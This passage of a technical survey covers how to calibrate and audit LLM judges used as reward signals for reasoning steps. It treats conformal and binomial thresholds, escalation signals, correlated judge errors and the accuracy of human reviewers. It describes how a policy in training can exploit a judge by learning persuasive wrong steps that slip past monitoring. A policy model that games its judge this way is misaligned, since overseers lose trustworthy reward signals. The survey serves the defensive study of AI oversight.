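| Judge's average plus the full human–judge gap | 2.5 | about 560 |
| The same with the best $\lambda$ | 2.2 | about 720 |
| Correction by sensitivity and specificity | 3.9 | about 220 |

Lee and colleagues show that the older method stays unbiased when the share of good cases differs between the labelled set and the cases under test, provided that the judge's error rates on good cases and on bad cases stay the same. Prediction-powered inference becomes biased under that shift. The older method therefore has an advantage for a team that relies on an old calibration set while its policy improves, but a team that makes fresh random checks every week has no such shift to correct for. Constant error rates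 are also doubtful in training, because a policy that learns to write persuasive wrong steps lowers the judge's specificity below the old estimate.

When labels are very scarce, accepting some bias can make an estimate more accurate overall. Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, estimate the judge's error rates and the model's failure rate together, keeping the error rates within a plausible range derived from the labelled cases. This reduced the mean squared error by up to 9%, and by up to about 30% when they also grouped cases by the judge's confidence. The gains were largest with the fewest labels, but the estimate is biased if the true error rates lie outside the range.

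### Choosing a more representative sample

Some teams want to know how well a judge's scores track human scores, for example to decide whether to use the judge. A small random sample can be unrepresentative by chance. In *Smarter Sampling for LLM Judges*, Unell, Dullerud and colleagues give a bound on how many human labels are needed to estimate the intraclass correlation between judge and human scores. They also propose seven ways to choose which cases humans label, the best of which improved precision by up to 41% over random sampling.

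The later *Metric Match* (Unell, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) uses other AI judges as stand-ins for people when choosing which items people should label. It draws 20 random subsets and measures how well the judge under test agrees with the other judges in each. People then label the subset where that agreement is closest to its value over the whole collection. Across 15 datasets, including summaries, stories and medical text, this reduced the average estimation error by 18.7% compared with a single random subset, and achieved the same accuracy with 32.5% fewer labels. It helped less in deciding whether a judge clears a set threshold, where it beat random choice in 65% of comparisons.

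However, the estimate is no longer unbiased. The method assumes that agreement among AI judges varies from subset to subset in much the same way as agreement with people, and it cannot detect errors that all the judges share. It suits a first look at a new judge. A plain random sample is safer for monitoring a judge whose verdicts already serve as rewards, since catching shared errors is a main reason to have people check such a judge.

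## Theory: when a confident verdict can stand without a person

The estimates above describe the judge's verdicts as a whole, but a team that uses the verdicts as rewards must also decide which ones to rely on. In selective evaluation, the judge's verdict on a case $x$ stands only if a confidence score $c(x)$ reaches a threshold $\lambda$. Otherwise the judge abstains, and the case goes to a stronger judge or a person. A strict threshold lets few errors through but escalates many cases.

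If verdicts stand whenever the judge's confidence is at least 0.9, we can expect 90% of them to be right only if that confidence matches the judge's accuracy, and judges tend to be overconfident. In *Trust or Escalate*, Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024) tested this threshold with GPT-4 on TL;DR, a collection of online posts with pairs of summaries that people had compared. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, the standing verdicts reached 90% agreement with the human majority in only 42% of runs.

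### Setting the threshold from human labels

Jung and colleagues choose the threshold with a calibration set. Suppose $n$ calibration cases pass a given threshold, and the judge disagrees with people on $k$ of them. The observed rate $k/n$ may be low by luck, so the method uses an upper bound, the highest true disagreement rate $R$ that would still produce $k$ or fewer disagreements with probability at least $\delta$:

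$$\hat R^+ = \sup\{R : P(\mathrm{Bin}(n,R) \le k) \ge \delta\}.$$

The threshold passes if this bound is at most $\alpha$, the disagreement rate the team will tolerate. The error level $\delta$ is the risk of certifying a threshold that is too loose.

As with clean samples, a threshold with no disagreements passes once $(1-\alpha)^n$ is at most $\delta$. At an error level of 0.1, a 90% agreement target takes 22 cases ($0.9^{22}=0.098$, while $0.9^{21}=0.109$) and a 99% target takes 230 ($0.99^{230}=0.099$). At the 90% target, one disagreement raises the requirement to 38 cases and two raise it to 52. With 100 confident cases, that target allows at most 5 disagreements.

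Jung and colleagues test thresholds in a fixed order, from strictest to loosest, stop at the first failure, and use the last threshold that passed. This avoids trying many thresholds and keeping one that only looks best by chance. The procedure can certify a bad threshold only if the first bad one passes its test, which happens with probability at most $\delta$, so every test can use the full $\delta$ however many there are. The first threshold must be one that at least 22 calibration cases meet, because with fewer it fails the test even if the judge made no errors on them.

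The result is a guarantee that, with probability at least $1-\delta$ over the choice of calibration set,

$$P(\text{judge agrees with people} \mid c(x) \ge \lambda) \ge 1-\alpha.$$

It holds for any judge and any confidence score. With a poor score, few verdicts stand.

### A cascade of judges

Jung and colleagues use simulated annotators to get a better confidence score. The judge sees five examples of one annotator's past choices and predicts the verdict on the new case. It repeats this for five annotators, and the confidence is the average probability of the favoured verdict. On chatbot answers, this cut GPT-4's calibration error by more than half compared with its ordinary output probabilities. Examples with random labels gave most of the same improvement, so imitating real people explains only part of it.

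The cascade starts with a cheap judge, Mistral-7B, and passes doubtful cases to GPT-3.5 and then GPT-4. Each judge has its own threshold, calibrated on the cases that earlier judges passed on. To keep the total risk at $\delta$, the method tests each judge at $\delta/3$. A judge with no disagreements in calibration then needs 33 calibration cases instead of 22 to certify 90% agreement, and 339 instead of 230 to certify 99%.

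On TL;DR, with 500 calibration cases, a 90% target and $\delta=0.1$, the results were:

| Rule | Coverage | Runs that reached 90% agreement |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, every verdict stands | 100% | 0% |
| GPT-4, confidence of at least 0.9 | 89.6% | 42.0% |
| GPT-4, threshold set by the observed rate $k/n$ | 57.7% | 47.5% |
| Cascade, thresholds set by the upper bound | 55.7% | 90.8% |

The third rule also uses human labels, but it leaves no safety margin, so it misses the target about half the time. The cascade met the target about as often as the theorem requires, and its two cheaper judges decided more than half of the cases it covered.

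All three judges predate 2025. *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement* (2026) repeated the experiment with newer open models, ending in GPT-OSS-120B. Its best version met the target in 92.7% of runs on Chatbot Arena, but in 79.2% on TL;DR and 51.6% on HH-RLHF, another set of human preferences between chatbot answers. Measuring agreement on a finite test set adds noise, but noise seems unlikely to explain a success rate near one half. Until somebody explains the shortfall, a team should test its own implementation on held-out labels before relying on the theorem.

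In Jung and colleagues' experiments, cases that none of the judges is sure about stay undecided. A checking scheme would send them to people, who may receive far more than they can review. If the cascade's coverage on TL;DR carried over to the running example, people would have to review 44,300 of the week's 100,000 steps, which would take nearly 12,000 hours at 16 minutes a step. With time for only 500 reviews, the judges would have to decide at least 99.5% of the steps, which is close to accepting every verdict. The team can set either the agreement target or the workload, but the judge's quality then determines the other.

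The undecided cases are also harder for people. Jung and colleagues collected three to five human labels for each of 600 chatbot comparisons. On average, 90.2% of annotators agreed with the majority on cases the AI judges had decided, compared with 81.5% on cases the judges had left undecided. A single reviewer's verdict on an escalated case is therefore less reliable than usual.

Other systems put more AI between the first judge and the person. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) sends doubtful cases to a second mode of evaluation before abstaining. This raises coverage, and the binomial guarantee still holds with two thresholds. In *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026), a cheap judge passes its uncertain cases to a stronger one, whose verdict is final. On prose graded without a reference answer, every language-model judge in that paper performed near chance but was confident. Escalating from one confident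 model to another might not expose such a failure, but calibrating against human labels would, because no threshold would meet a demanding target.

### SCOPE and guarantees that hold on average

SCOPE, from Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026), in *SCOPE*, comes from conformal prediction, a family of methods that use labelled cases to set limits for the next case. For its confidence signal, SCOPE shows the judge each pair of answers in both orders and averages the two probabilities, so a judge that simply favours the first position looks unsure. It then picks the loosest threshold at which

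$$\frac{k+1}{n} \le \alpha.$$

SCOPE's condition is much easier to meet than the binomial test used by Jung and colleagues. With a 10% error limit, 10 confident cases without a disagreement are enough for SCOPE, compared with 22 for the binomial test. Out of 100 confident cases, SCOPE allows 9 disagreements instead of 5.

SCOPE needs fewer labels because its guarantee is weaker. Jung and colleagues limit the chance that a team's calibration set gives it too loose a threshold. SCOPE is designed to keep the error rate within the limit on average across the calibration sets a team might have drawn. On MT-Bench, accepted verdicts from Skywork-Critic, a specialised judge, had an average error rate of 9.8%, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points between splits. If the spread was roughly symmetrical, nearly half the splits exceeded the 10% limit.

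Even the average guarantee, which Badshah and colleagues state for any judge and any confidence score, fails in some cases. Suppose the score is useless because the judge is wrong on 12% of cases at every confidence level. The ten most confident calibration cases will all be correct 28% of the time, and SCOPE will then accept some verdicts. Whatever it accepts has an error rate of 12%, so the average is also 12%. The proof wrongly treats the new case as interchangeable with the calibration cases after those cases have determined the threshold. The binomial method would certify a threshold for this judge at most 10% of the time.

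*Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (Angelopoulos, 2026) gives a version that does hold. It adds a margin to the error limit, and the size of the margin depends on how far the chosen threshold moves when one calibration case is removed. In an image-classification test with 1,000 calibration cases, the estimated margin was only 0.6 percentage points. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) proves that the excess error shrinks as the calibration set grows, but that no method of this kind can remove it entirely without further assumptions. In SCOPE's main experiments, the average error was 9.7% to 9.9% against a limit of 10%, so the flaw did little harm there. The flaw matters most when the confidence score carries little information.

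On MT-Bench, SCOPE accepted 25% to 54% of verdicts, depending on the judge, and Badshah and colleagues' version of *Trust or Escalate* accepted 17% to 23%. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the weaker guarantee, because that version of *Trust or Escalate* measured confidence by a vote among five simulated annotators. This measure can take only three values, so the test could do little except accept the unanimous cases.

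Coverage was far lower on JudgeBench, which includes mathematics, reasoning and code. With the same 10% limit, SCOPE accepted 2.3% of Qwen2.5-7B's verdicts and 11.4% of Qwen2.5-14B's. Both judges were right only about 60% of the time. Claude Opus 4.6 agreed with 95.6% of JudgeBench's labels in Norman and colleagues' tests, so it could meet a 90% target without abstaining. The low coverage is therefore due more to the use of small, older judges than to reasoning as a subject.

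SCOPE's order swap needs a pair of answers, so it can't be used on a verdict about a single step. The binomial test is easier to apply to step grading because it needs only a right-or-wrong verdict and a confidence score. But it assumes that cases are independent, so 22 steps from three solutions would not count as 22 independent cases. *Conformal Certification of Reasoning Trace Prefixes* (2026) avoids this problem by treating each whole solution as one case and certifying an opening stretch of it. Steps within a solution can then depend on one another in any way, but people have to label whole solutions.

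### Intervals for judge scores

Some judges give a score, such as a number from 1 to 5, instead of a verdict. Sheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing Uncertainty of LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested nine conformal methods that put an interval around such a score. All nine are more elaborate than the basic method, which measures the gap between the judge's score and the human score on each calibration case. With 199 calibration cases and a 90% target, the basic method takes the 180th smallest gap, $q$, and reports the judge's score plus or minus $q$. If new cases resemble the calibration cases, the interval contains the human score at least 90% of the time.

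This guarantee covers every case the judge scores, whereas the other two cover only the verdicts that stand. It doesn't identify which cases need a person. A team could escalate the cases with wide intervals (some of the nine methods vary the width from case to case), but the 90% guarantee would not then apply to the rest, because it is an average over all cases and narrow intervals might miss the human score more often than wide ones.

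For the factual consistency of news summaries, the intervals were usefully narrow, at about 0.6 to 1.3 points. Sheng and colleagues also tested ratings of written solutions to GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems. The intervals that reached 90% coverage were about 2.8 to 3.9 points wide on a scale that spans 4, so they ruled out little. Narrower intervals fell short of 90%, some by more than ten percentage points. Sheng and colleagues suggest that the sample of about 200 solutions was too small. But the theorem also holds for small samples, so a shortfall averaged over 30 random splits suggests that some methods did not meet its conditions in practice.

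### What a certified threshold leaves open

An agreement target can be almost meaningless for step grading. In the running example, the judge disagreed with people on 40 of 500 random steps. That passes the binomial test for 90% agreement without any abstention, even though the judge accepts 40% of the steps that people reject. The team could instead certify that the judge catches at least 90% of bad steps. For this, it needs 22 steps that people rejected, and the judge must have rejected all of them too. If one step in ten is bad, people would have to review about 220 random steps to find 22 bad ones, which would take nearly 60 hours.

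The guarantees also apply only to the average over all the verdicts that stand. Suppose 95% of those verdicts concern algebra, where the judge disagrees with people 5% of the time, and 5% concern proofs by induction, where it disagrees 60% of the time. Overall disagreement is below 8%, so the judge meets a 90% agreement target even though people disagree with most of its verdicts on induction. *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (2026) recommends reporting a judge's accuracy separately under eight conditions, such as factual errors, logical errors and omissions, because two judges with similar totals can fail for very different reasons.

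In *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026), a single threshold broke the error limit for at least one group in 47% of trials after a moderate change in the mix of groups. Controlling the error in each group addresses this, but it leads to more abstention and requires more labels. For six kinds of step, a 90% guarantee covering all six at once requires 39 labelled cases of each kind, 234 in all, even if the judge makes no mistakes.

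Each guarantee covers only agreement with the people who labelled the calibration set. When Badshah and colleagues flipped 5% of the calibration labels at random, Llama 3.1 70B's coverage on MT-Bench fell from 55% to 15%. Its real error rate also fell, to about 5%, because the wrong labels made the judge look worse than it was. Random mistakes by reviewers therefore reduce coverage. But a mistake that the reviewers and the judge share counts as agreement, so a threshold that meets the guarantee can still accept it.

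### When new cases stop resembling the calibration set

All these methods assume that the calibration cases and the new ones are exchangeable, meaning that nothing in the data would reveal which cases came first. Jung and colleagues tested a mild breach of this assumption by calibrating on answers from one group of chatbots and testing on answers from another. The guarantee held in at least 90% of runs at every target, though coverage was somewhat lower. Badshah and colleagues found a worse case, in which thresholds calibrated on RewardBench, where the judges do well, produced error rates of up to 20% on Chatbot Arena, twice the limit. Thresholds calibrated on Chatbot Arena were stricter than necessary on RewardBench.

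A policy in training is likely to shift in the harmful direction, because the reward favours whatever the judge accepts. Suppose that, at calibration, 2% of standing verdicts are confident false acceptances, and that training makes the steps behind them ten times as common relative to all others. The error rate rises to about 17%, even though the judge is as confident as before and the threshold hasn't moved.

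Reweighting, the repair that needs no new labels, gives more weight to the old calibration cases that look most like the new ones. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026) sets out two conditions for it: people would still give the same case the same label, and the old cases cover everything that now occurs. The second condition fails when the policy has just learned a new trick, because no old case resembles it. Even when both conditions hold, the weights are hard to estimate for complex data such as text, and errors in them void the guarantee, as *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) notes.

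Recalibration on fresh outputs is more dependable. *C-GRPO* (Fayyazi, Azizi and colleagues, 2026) builds it into reinforcement learning on mathematics, science and code. The current policy periodically answers a held-out set of problems again, and the system resets its thresholds from the results. The thresholds control how many answers to sample for each problem, not whether a judge's verdict stands, and an answer key or test program supplies the labels automatically. If people had to label reasoning steps instead, each round of 500 would take about 130 hours, and the guarantee would start to go out of date at the next policy update.

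A team can also update the evidence for each threshold continuously, as in *Conformal Selective Acting* (2026), which uses a betting method like AAELI's. The team also needs to check cases on which the system abstained, or the threshold can never loosen. Checking only a random share of cases keeps the guarantee valid, but it multiplies the bound on the expected time to certify a threshold by one over that share, which is 200 at the running example's audit rate of 0.5%.

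The team can also make the assumption true by holding back rewards. The judge grades a batch, people review a random 500 of the verdicts, and the team uses those reviews to set the threshold before releasing rewards for the verdicts that pass. The calibration set is then a random sample of the cases it has to represent, however much the policy has changed. Each batch requires another 130 hours of review, and the policy cannot learn from the batch until the reviewers have finished.

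## Benchmark experiments: which signals find a judge's mistakes

Whatever threshold a team sets, an escalation signal is useful only if it ranks the judge's mistakes ahead of its correct verdicts. The usual measure is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen mistake looks more doubtful than a randomly chosen correct verdict. A perfect signal scores 1, and one that is no better than chance scores 0.5.

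Researchers have mainly tested five kinds of signal:

| Signal | How to compute it |
|---|---|
| Stated confidence | Ask the judge how sure it is, for example from 0 to 100 |
| Answer probabilities | Read off the probability the judge gives each possible verdict, then take the highest one, the gap between the top two, or the entropy (how evenly the probability is spread) |
| Variation across repeated runs | Have the judge grade the same case several times, with some randomness, and measure how much its verdicts vary |
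| Disagreement between judges | Have several models grade the case and flag it if their verdicts differ |
| Trained failure predictor | Train a second model on human-labelled cases to predict from such signals whether the judge is wrong |

### Repeated grading of steps and proofs

*Uncertainty-aware Step-wise Verification with Generative Reward Models* (Ye, Melo and colleagues, 2025) compared signals on 1,152 human-labelled steps from solutions to competition mathematics problems. People had marked 129 of the steps as wrong. The judge was Qwen2-Math-72B, an open model from 2024.

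Their own signal, CoT entropy, uses repeated runs. The judge writes ten critiques of a step, each ending in a verdict. The method combines the verdict probabilities from all ten into one probability $p$ that the step contains an error, and computes

$$-p\log p-(1-p)\log(1-p).$$

This is zero when every critique firmly supports the same verdict and highest when $p$ is one half.

| Signal | AUROC |
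|---|---|
| CoT entropy | 0.68 |
| Variety of meaning among the critiques (two versions) | 0.62 and 0.66 |
| Random scores | 0.52 |
| Average token probability of the critiques | 0.41 |
| P(True): the judge compares its verdict with ten alternatives and gives the probability that it is true | 0.33 |

The last two are worse than chance, so the judge's mistakes tended to look more certain than its correct verdicts. Reversing the P(True) ranking would have given 0.67, almost as good as the best signal, but a team would need human labels to discover that.

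Even an AUROC of 0.68 is modest, and it mainly measures how well entropy finds correct steps that the judge rejected. The judge graded 77% of the steps correctly, fewer than the 89% it would have got right by accepting every step, and its published scores imply that about 220 of its 260 mistakes were false rejections. The AUROC is therefore weak evidence of how well entropy finds false acceptances, which are the errors a policy can exploit.

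Repeated runs also can't expose a mistake that the judge makes every time. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) inserted errors into 48 solutions to problems from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad and had judges grade the whole proofs. Two experts agreed with each other more closely than any model agreed with the expert grades. The judges ran at a setting that suppresses randomness, which makes the grades more consistent but removes some of the variation that could flag a doubtful grade. The researchers also tried a method in which the judge argues for each possible grade and then rates the arguments, making more attempts on uncertain cases. This reduced the grading error by 14% compared with an earlier automatic grader.

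### Training a predictor of judge failure

Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Performance Predictors*, trained a failure predictor for content moderation, where a language model decides whether a text or video falls into a harmful category. The model answers yes, no, "inconclusive evidence" or "inconclusive definition". The predictor combines the answer probabilities, the model's stated confidence and any use of the two inconclusive options to estimate whether the answer is right. The predictor is a simple linear model, trained on about 3,500 labelled examples for text and 800 for video.

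On text, the predictor had a higher AUROC than the best answer-probability signal for all seven models tested. The gain was large for GPT-4o-mini (0.84 to 0.93) and negligible for GPT-4o (0.905 to 0.906). On video, the predictor did better for three of nine models and worse for six, including Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, where the AUROC fell from 0.75 to 0.68. Combining signals therefore helped reliably only on text, which was easier and had a larger training set.

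Removing stated confidence from the combined signals raised costs by roughly 5–15%. Asking the models to reason before answering made them more confident without improving calibration, so Bachar and colleagues left those versions out of their main results.

They also estimated the cost of escalation. Reviewing a case cost about 64% as much as missing a mistake, so a review saved money only if the model was more than 64% likely to be wrong. With GPT-4o-mini on text, the predictor escalated 148 of about 900 cases, compared with 331 for the cheapest simple signal. The reported cost was $38 with the predictor, $132 with the simple signal, and $127 when every verdict was trusted.

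These figures overstate the saving. When a reviewer catches a mistake, the cost formula leaves out the cost of that mistake and then also subtracts it, so it counts the saving twice. With each saving counted once, the predictor's total is roughly $120 to $130. That is far below the simple signal's total of over $200, but about the same as the cost of trusting every verdict. In a training run, a false acceptance could cost far more than a review because the policy learns from it, and it would then be worth escalating verdicts with a much lower chance of error.

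There seems to be no published test of a predictor trained on human verdicts about reasoning steps. The closest work is *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026), which presents BetaPRM. For each step, BetaPRM estimates the chance that the solution will reach the right answer and how reliable that estimate is. It learned to do both from data in which a model continued each partial solution 16 times and a program counted the correct answers. Using the reliability estimate to decide where to spend computation cut the text generated by up to a third and slightly improved accuracy. But the training data measures how often solutions reach the right answer, not whether people endorse the steps, and BetaPRM handles uncertain cases with more computation instead of sending them to people.

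### Separating a judge's ignorance from disagreement among experts

A judge's uncertainty can come from a lack of information about what experts think (epistemic uncertainty) or from disagreement among the experts (aleatoric uncertainty). If half of all mathematicians would accept a proof sketch as complete, a judge that predicts a 50% chance of approval is right, and asking one more mathematician would barely improve its prediction. *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels* (Lail, 2026) separates the two kinds of uncertainty so that experts can label the cases where the judge lacks information.

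The judge first predicts the share of experts who would give each label, $\hat q$. The method treats this prediction as worth $\lambda$ expert labels and adds any real ones. If $n$ experts have labelled the case and $c$ is their tally, the combined estimate is

$$m=\frac{\lambda\hat q+c}{\lambda+n}.$$

A regression fitted to the labels already collected sets $\lambda$ for each case, using features such as the judge's stated confidence and how closely the case resembles others that people have labelled.

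Suppose $m$ is 50% approval for two steps. For the first, it comes only from a prediction worth 5 labels. For the second, it comes from the same prediction plus 100 human labels. One more approval would raise the first estimate to 58% and the second only to 50.5%. Entropy depends only on $m$, so it ranks the two steps equally. Lail splits it into two parts:

$$H(m)=\mathbb{E}[H(p)]+I(y;p).$$

Here $p$ is the true division of expert opinion and $y$ is one further label. The first part is the expected disagreement among experts. The second is the judge's uncertainty about $p$, measured by how much another label is expected to reveal about it. In the example, the second part is about 19 times as large for the first step.

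Lail first tested the method on 500 imaginary three-sided dice with known biases. Each roll stood for one expert's label, so a nearly fair die represented experts who disagreed. The judge, GPT-5.6 Terra, read a description of each die, predicted the results of 100 rolls and stated its confidence. The error below is the sum of the gaps between the predicted and true probabilities of the three faces.

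| Information about the bias | Judge's error (0 to 2) | Stated confidence (0 to 100) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.53 | 90.9 |
| Weak | 0.54 | 0.4 |
| Its direction | 0.34 or 0.41 (the paper gives both) | 59.1 |
| Strong | 0.007 | 14.8 |

The judge reported near-certainty when it had no information, and a confidence of only 15 when its predictions were nearly perfect. Across individual dice, higher confidence went with slightly larger errors (a rank correlation of 0.22), and choosing the dice with the lowest confidence was no better than choosing at random. Separate estimates of ignorance and disagreement did much better. Estimated ignorance correlated at 0.66 with the judge's error and only 0.08 with true disagreement. Estimated disagreement correlated at 0.45 with true disagreement and −0.12 with error.

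The second test used ChaosNLI, a collection of language-inference questions, each labelled by 100 people. Lail took 3,113 questions and gave the method between 0 and 10 of the human labels for each. Each escalation rule then selected 311 of the questions (10%) to receive more labels. The score is the total reduction in error, measured as it was for the dice.

| Rule for choosing questions | Error removed |
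|---|---|
| Greatest estimated ignorance | 15.0 |
| Fewest labels so far | 14.3 |
| Greatest expected error reduction from one more label | 12.7 |
| Random choice | 8.3 |
| Highest entropy of the judge's prediction | 8.2 |
| Lowest stated confidence | 8.1 |

Ranking by ignorance removed 83% more error than ranking by entropy. Sending the questions with the fewest labels, which needs no model of uncertainty, did nearly as well, and the difference between those two rules is well within the noise. In the regression, the judge's predictions were about equally trustworthy on every question, each worth around five labels, so estimated ignorance depended mostly on the number of labels already collected.

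The 15.0 figure is also tentative. It comes from an exploratory comparison of seven rules, and the advantage over entropy was inconclusive at budgets below 10%. The comparison planned in advance, between the third rule and entropy, had a 95% interval that included zero.

Counting labels would help little in the running example, where 99,500 of the week's 100,000 steps have none. The part of the method that estimates how far to trust each prediction could help there, but ChaosNLI barely tested it. More important for escalation, entropy and stated confidence did no better than random choice. Gao and colleagues found much the same when they used judges' uncertainty to choose cases for audit. Both tests concern estimates of human opinion, not the detection of wrong steps. On the reasoning steps that Ye and colleagues tested, ignorance was almost as useful as total uncertainty for finding the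 judge's mistakes, which suggests that expert disagreement may be a smaller problem in mathematics.

### Disagreement between judges

A panel of judges can flag a step when its members give different verdicts, but it can't flag a mistake they all make. More of these mistakes remain when the judges tend to fail on the same cases.

In the running example, about 10,000 of the week's steps are bad and the judge accepts 40% of them. If we add two judges with the same error rates and all three make their errors independently, they all accept a bad step with probability 0.4³, or 6.4%. The panel would then fail to flag about 640 bad steps.

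Suppose that on 60% of steps the judges share the knowledge or misconception that decides the verdict, so they always agree, and on the other 40% they decide independently. This gives any two judges an error correlation of 0.6. They all accept 2,400 of the 6,000 bad steps in the first group and 256 of the 4,000 in the second. The total is 2,656, more than four times as many as if they decided independently on every step.

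| Error correlation | Bad steps that all three judges accept | Steps flagged by disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 640 | about 18,700 |
| 0.4 | 1,984 | about 11,200 |
| 0.6 | 2,656 | about 7,500 |

Correlated judges also disagree less often, so a rise in agreement can look like an improvement. Even at a correlation of 0.6, they disagree on about 15 times as many steps as the reviewers can check.

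Real proofs show a similar pattern. In *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (Grayzel, 2026), three inexpensive open models graded 1,000 olympiad proofs that experts had already graded. The models saw a reference solution, and a proof passed if it scored at least 6 out of 7. The published rates imply that the individual judges passed 63, 120 and 183 of the 659 proofs that the experts had failed. If their errors were independent, all three would have passed about 3 of these proofs. All three passed 45, which is about one in seven of the 310 proofs they passed unanimously.

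At the same rates, escalating on disagreement would have sent 233 of the 1,000 proofs to people, including 80 of the 137 that the majority vote got wrong. The error rate was 34% among flagged proofs and 7% among the rest. So disagreement is a useful signal on proofs, but it missed 57 mistakes, most of them false acceptances. *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (2025), which introduced the benchmark, reports a correlation of at least 0.93 between an automatic grader's average scores for 14 models and those of experts, but still recommends human verification of individual results.

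Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured shared errors on 1,000 ChaosNLI questions with nine models from seven families. The average correlation between two judges' errors, $\bar\phi$, was 0.39. A standard formula converts this into the number of independent votes that $k$ judges are worth:

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\bar\phi}.$$

For the nine judges this is 2.2, and adding more judges at the same correlation could not raise it above 2.6. The panel's majority vote was right on 72.0% of questions, about the same as its best member (71.8%). Choosing models from different developers helped little, since the highest correlation was 0.60, between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Asking the judges to reason before answering raised the average correlation to 0.46.

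In *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, Li and colleagues applied the same formula to their larger panel and got 2.0 to 2.2 votes, depending on the dataset. By this measure, going from 9 judges to 32 added nothing. Another panel of 32 was worth 1.7 votes on online comments that people had labelled for toxicity. Reordering the answer options changed some verdicts, but the new verdicts still tended to share the other judges' errors.

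Even when a large panel's majority vote performs poorly, disagreement among its members can reveal most of its mistakes. When Kohli's nine judges all agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with 37% when at least one dissented. Flagging every disagreement therefore caught about 90% of the majority vote's mistakes, but it also flagged 68% of all questions. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote of 15 models scored 84.3% on legal questions, below the best single model's 90.5%, because models that failed usually chose the same wrong option. Yet at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, so a person with enough time could have caught nearly all the vote's mistakes by reviewing every question on which the models disagreed.

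Voting can help when the judges' strengths differ enough. *SynthAVE* (2026) combined 21 judge configurations to check product data for online shops. Their votes were equivalent to only 2.6 independent votes, but the panel outperformed every individual judge. The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families, so on that task adding another family helped more than adding another prompt.

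Better models may not solve the problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions. Among 71 models on one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had guessed at random. Among 349 models on another, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% by chance. On both leaderboards, more accurate models shared more of their errors, even after accounting for whether models had the same developer. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found the same trend in 130 models, using a measure that adjusts for accuracy. Neither study includes models from 2026, and both examined answers to questions, not verdicts on reasoning.

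A judge may also miss more mistakes when it is similar to the policy. Goel and colleagues had nine judges grade free-text answers without an answer key, and each judge gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled its own. The correlation between similarity and score averaged 0.84, but was 0.35 to 0.65 after they controlled for the graded model's accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of Llama 3.1 70B's, although Llama had done better on the multiple-choice version of the questions (51% against 41%). Kim and colleagues likewise found that judges overrate models less accurate than themselves, because a judge marks a wrong answer as right if it would have given the same one. A step judge that shares the policy's misconceptions could approve the resulting steps with full confidence.

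### Mistakes that no signal marks

In the panel example with a correlation of 0.6, reviewers who spent all 500 checks on flagged steps would find about 190 bad steps, but none of the 2,656 bad steps that every judge had accepted. If the judges were also confident and gave the same verdict on every run, the other simple signals would miss those steps too. A random sample of 500 steps from the whole week would contain only about 50 bad steps, but all three judges would have accepted about 13 of them. That is enough to show that such mistakes exist and to estimate that they make up 2.7% of all steps, give or take 1.4 points.

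A trained failure predictor could learn to flag some confident mistakes, but only if its training data includes such mistakes and its inputs distinguish them from correct verdicts. If people labeled only doubtful cases, the training data would leave out confident mistakes. So the predictor also depends on random checks to first find a new kind of confident, shared mistake.

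## Experiments with human reviewers: how well people check AI verdicts

The calculations so far treat the human verdict as correct. But suppose 3% of the steps a judge accepts are bad, and reviewers recognise only 60% of the bad steps they read. The audit will then report an error rate of 3% × 0.6, or 1.8%. If the judge accepts 90,000 steps in a week, the team would believe that about 1,600 bad steps had earned rewards, when the real number was 2,700.

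A larger sample doesn't correct this. With 500 reviews, the margin of error is about 1.2 points, so the true error rate of 3% lies at the edge of the interval, but with 5,000 reviews the margin shrinks to 0.4 points and the interval excludes the true rate. Missed errors also weaken the evidence from a sample in which reviewers find no errors. If they miss 40% of errors, the upper bound on the error rate after 300 such checks is about 1.7%, not 1%.

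Reviewers also reject good steps. If they catch a share $s$ of the bad steps and wrongly reject a share $f$ of the good ones, then with a true error rate $e$ they reject

$$r = s\,e + f\,(1-e).$$

If reviewers in the example wrongly rejected 1% of good steps, the reported rate would be 2.8%. That is nearly the true rate, but about a third of the rejections would be mistakes. If they wrongly rejected 5% of good steps, the reported rate would be 6.7%, more than twice the true rate. Solving for $e$ gives the correction $(r-f)/(s-f)$, which Lee and colleagues also apply to AI judges. It requires good estimates of the reviewers' $s$ and $f$.

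### How well people check reasoning

The largest set of human verdicts on AI-written proofs is *The Open Proof Corpus* (Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues, 2025). Thirteen experts, all former contestants at the International Mathematical Olympiad or finalists in their country's selection for it, marked 5,062 proofs as correct or incorrect. About a tenth of the proofs were graded by two experts, who agreed on 90.4% of them. If each expert errs independently with probability $p$, then $0.904=(1-p)^2+p^2$, which gives an error rate of about 5%.

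Most disagreements arose because one expert overlooked an error in the proof. If all the experts' mistakes were of this kind, each expert missed about 8% of the flawed proofs. The real figure could be higher, because a flaw that both experts overlook counts as agreement. The experts also worked in good conditions. They often had an official solution to compare with, they could decline to grade a proof, and a coordinator followed up on disagreements.

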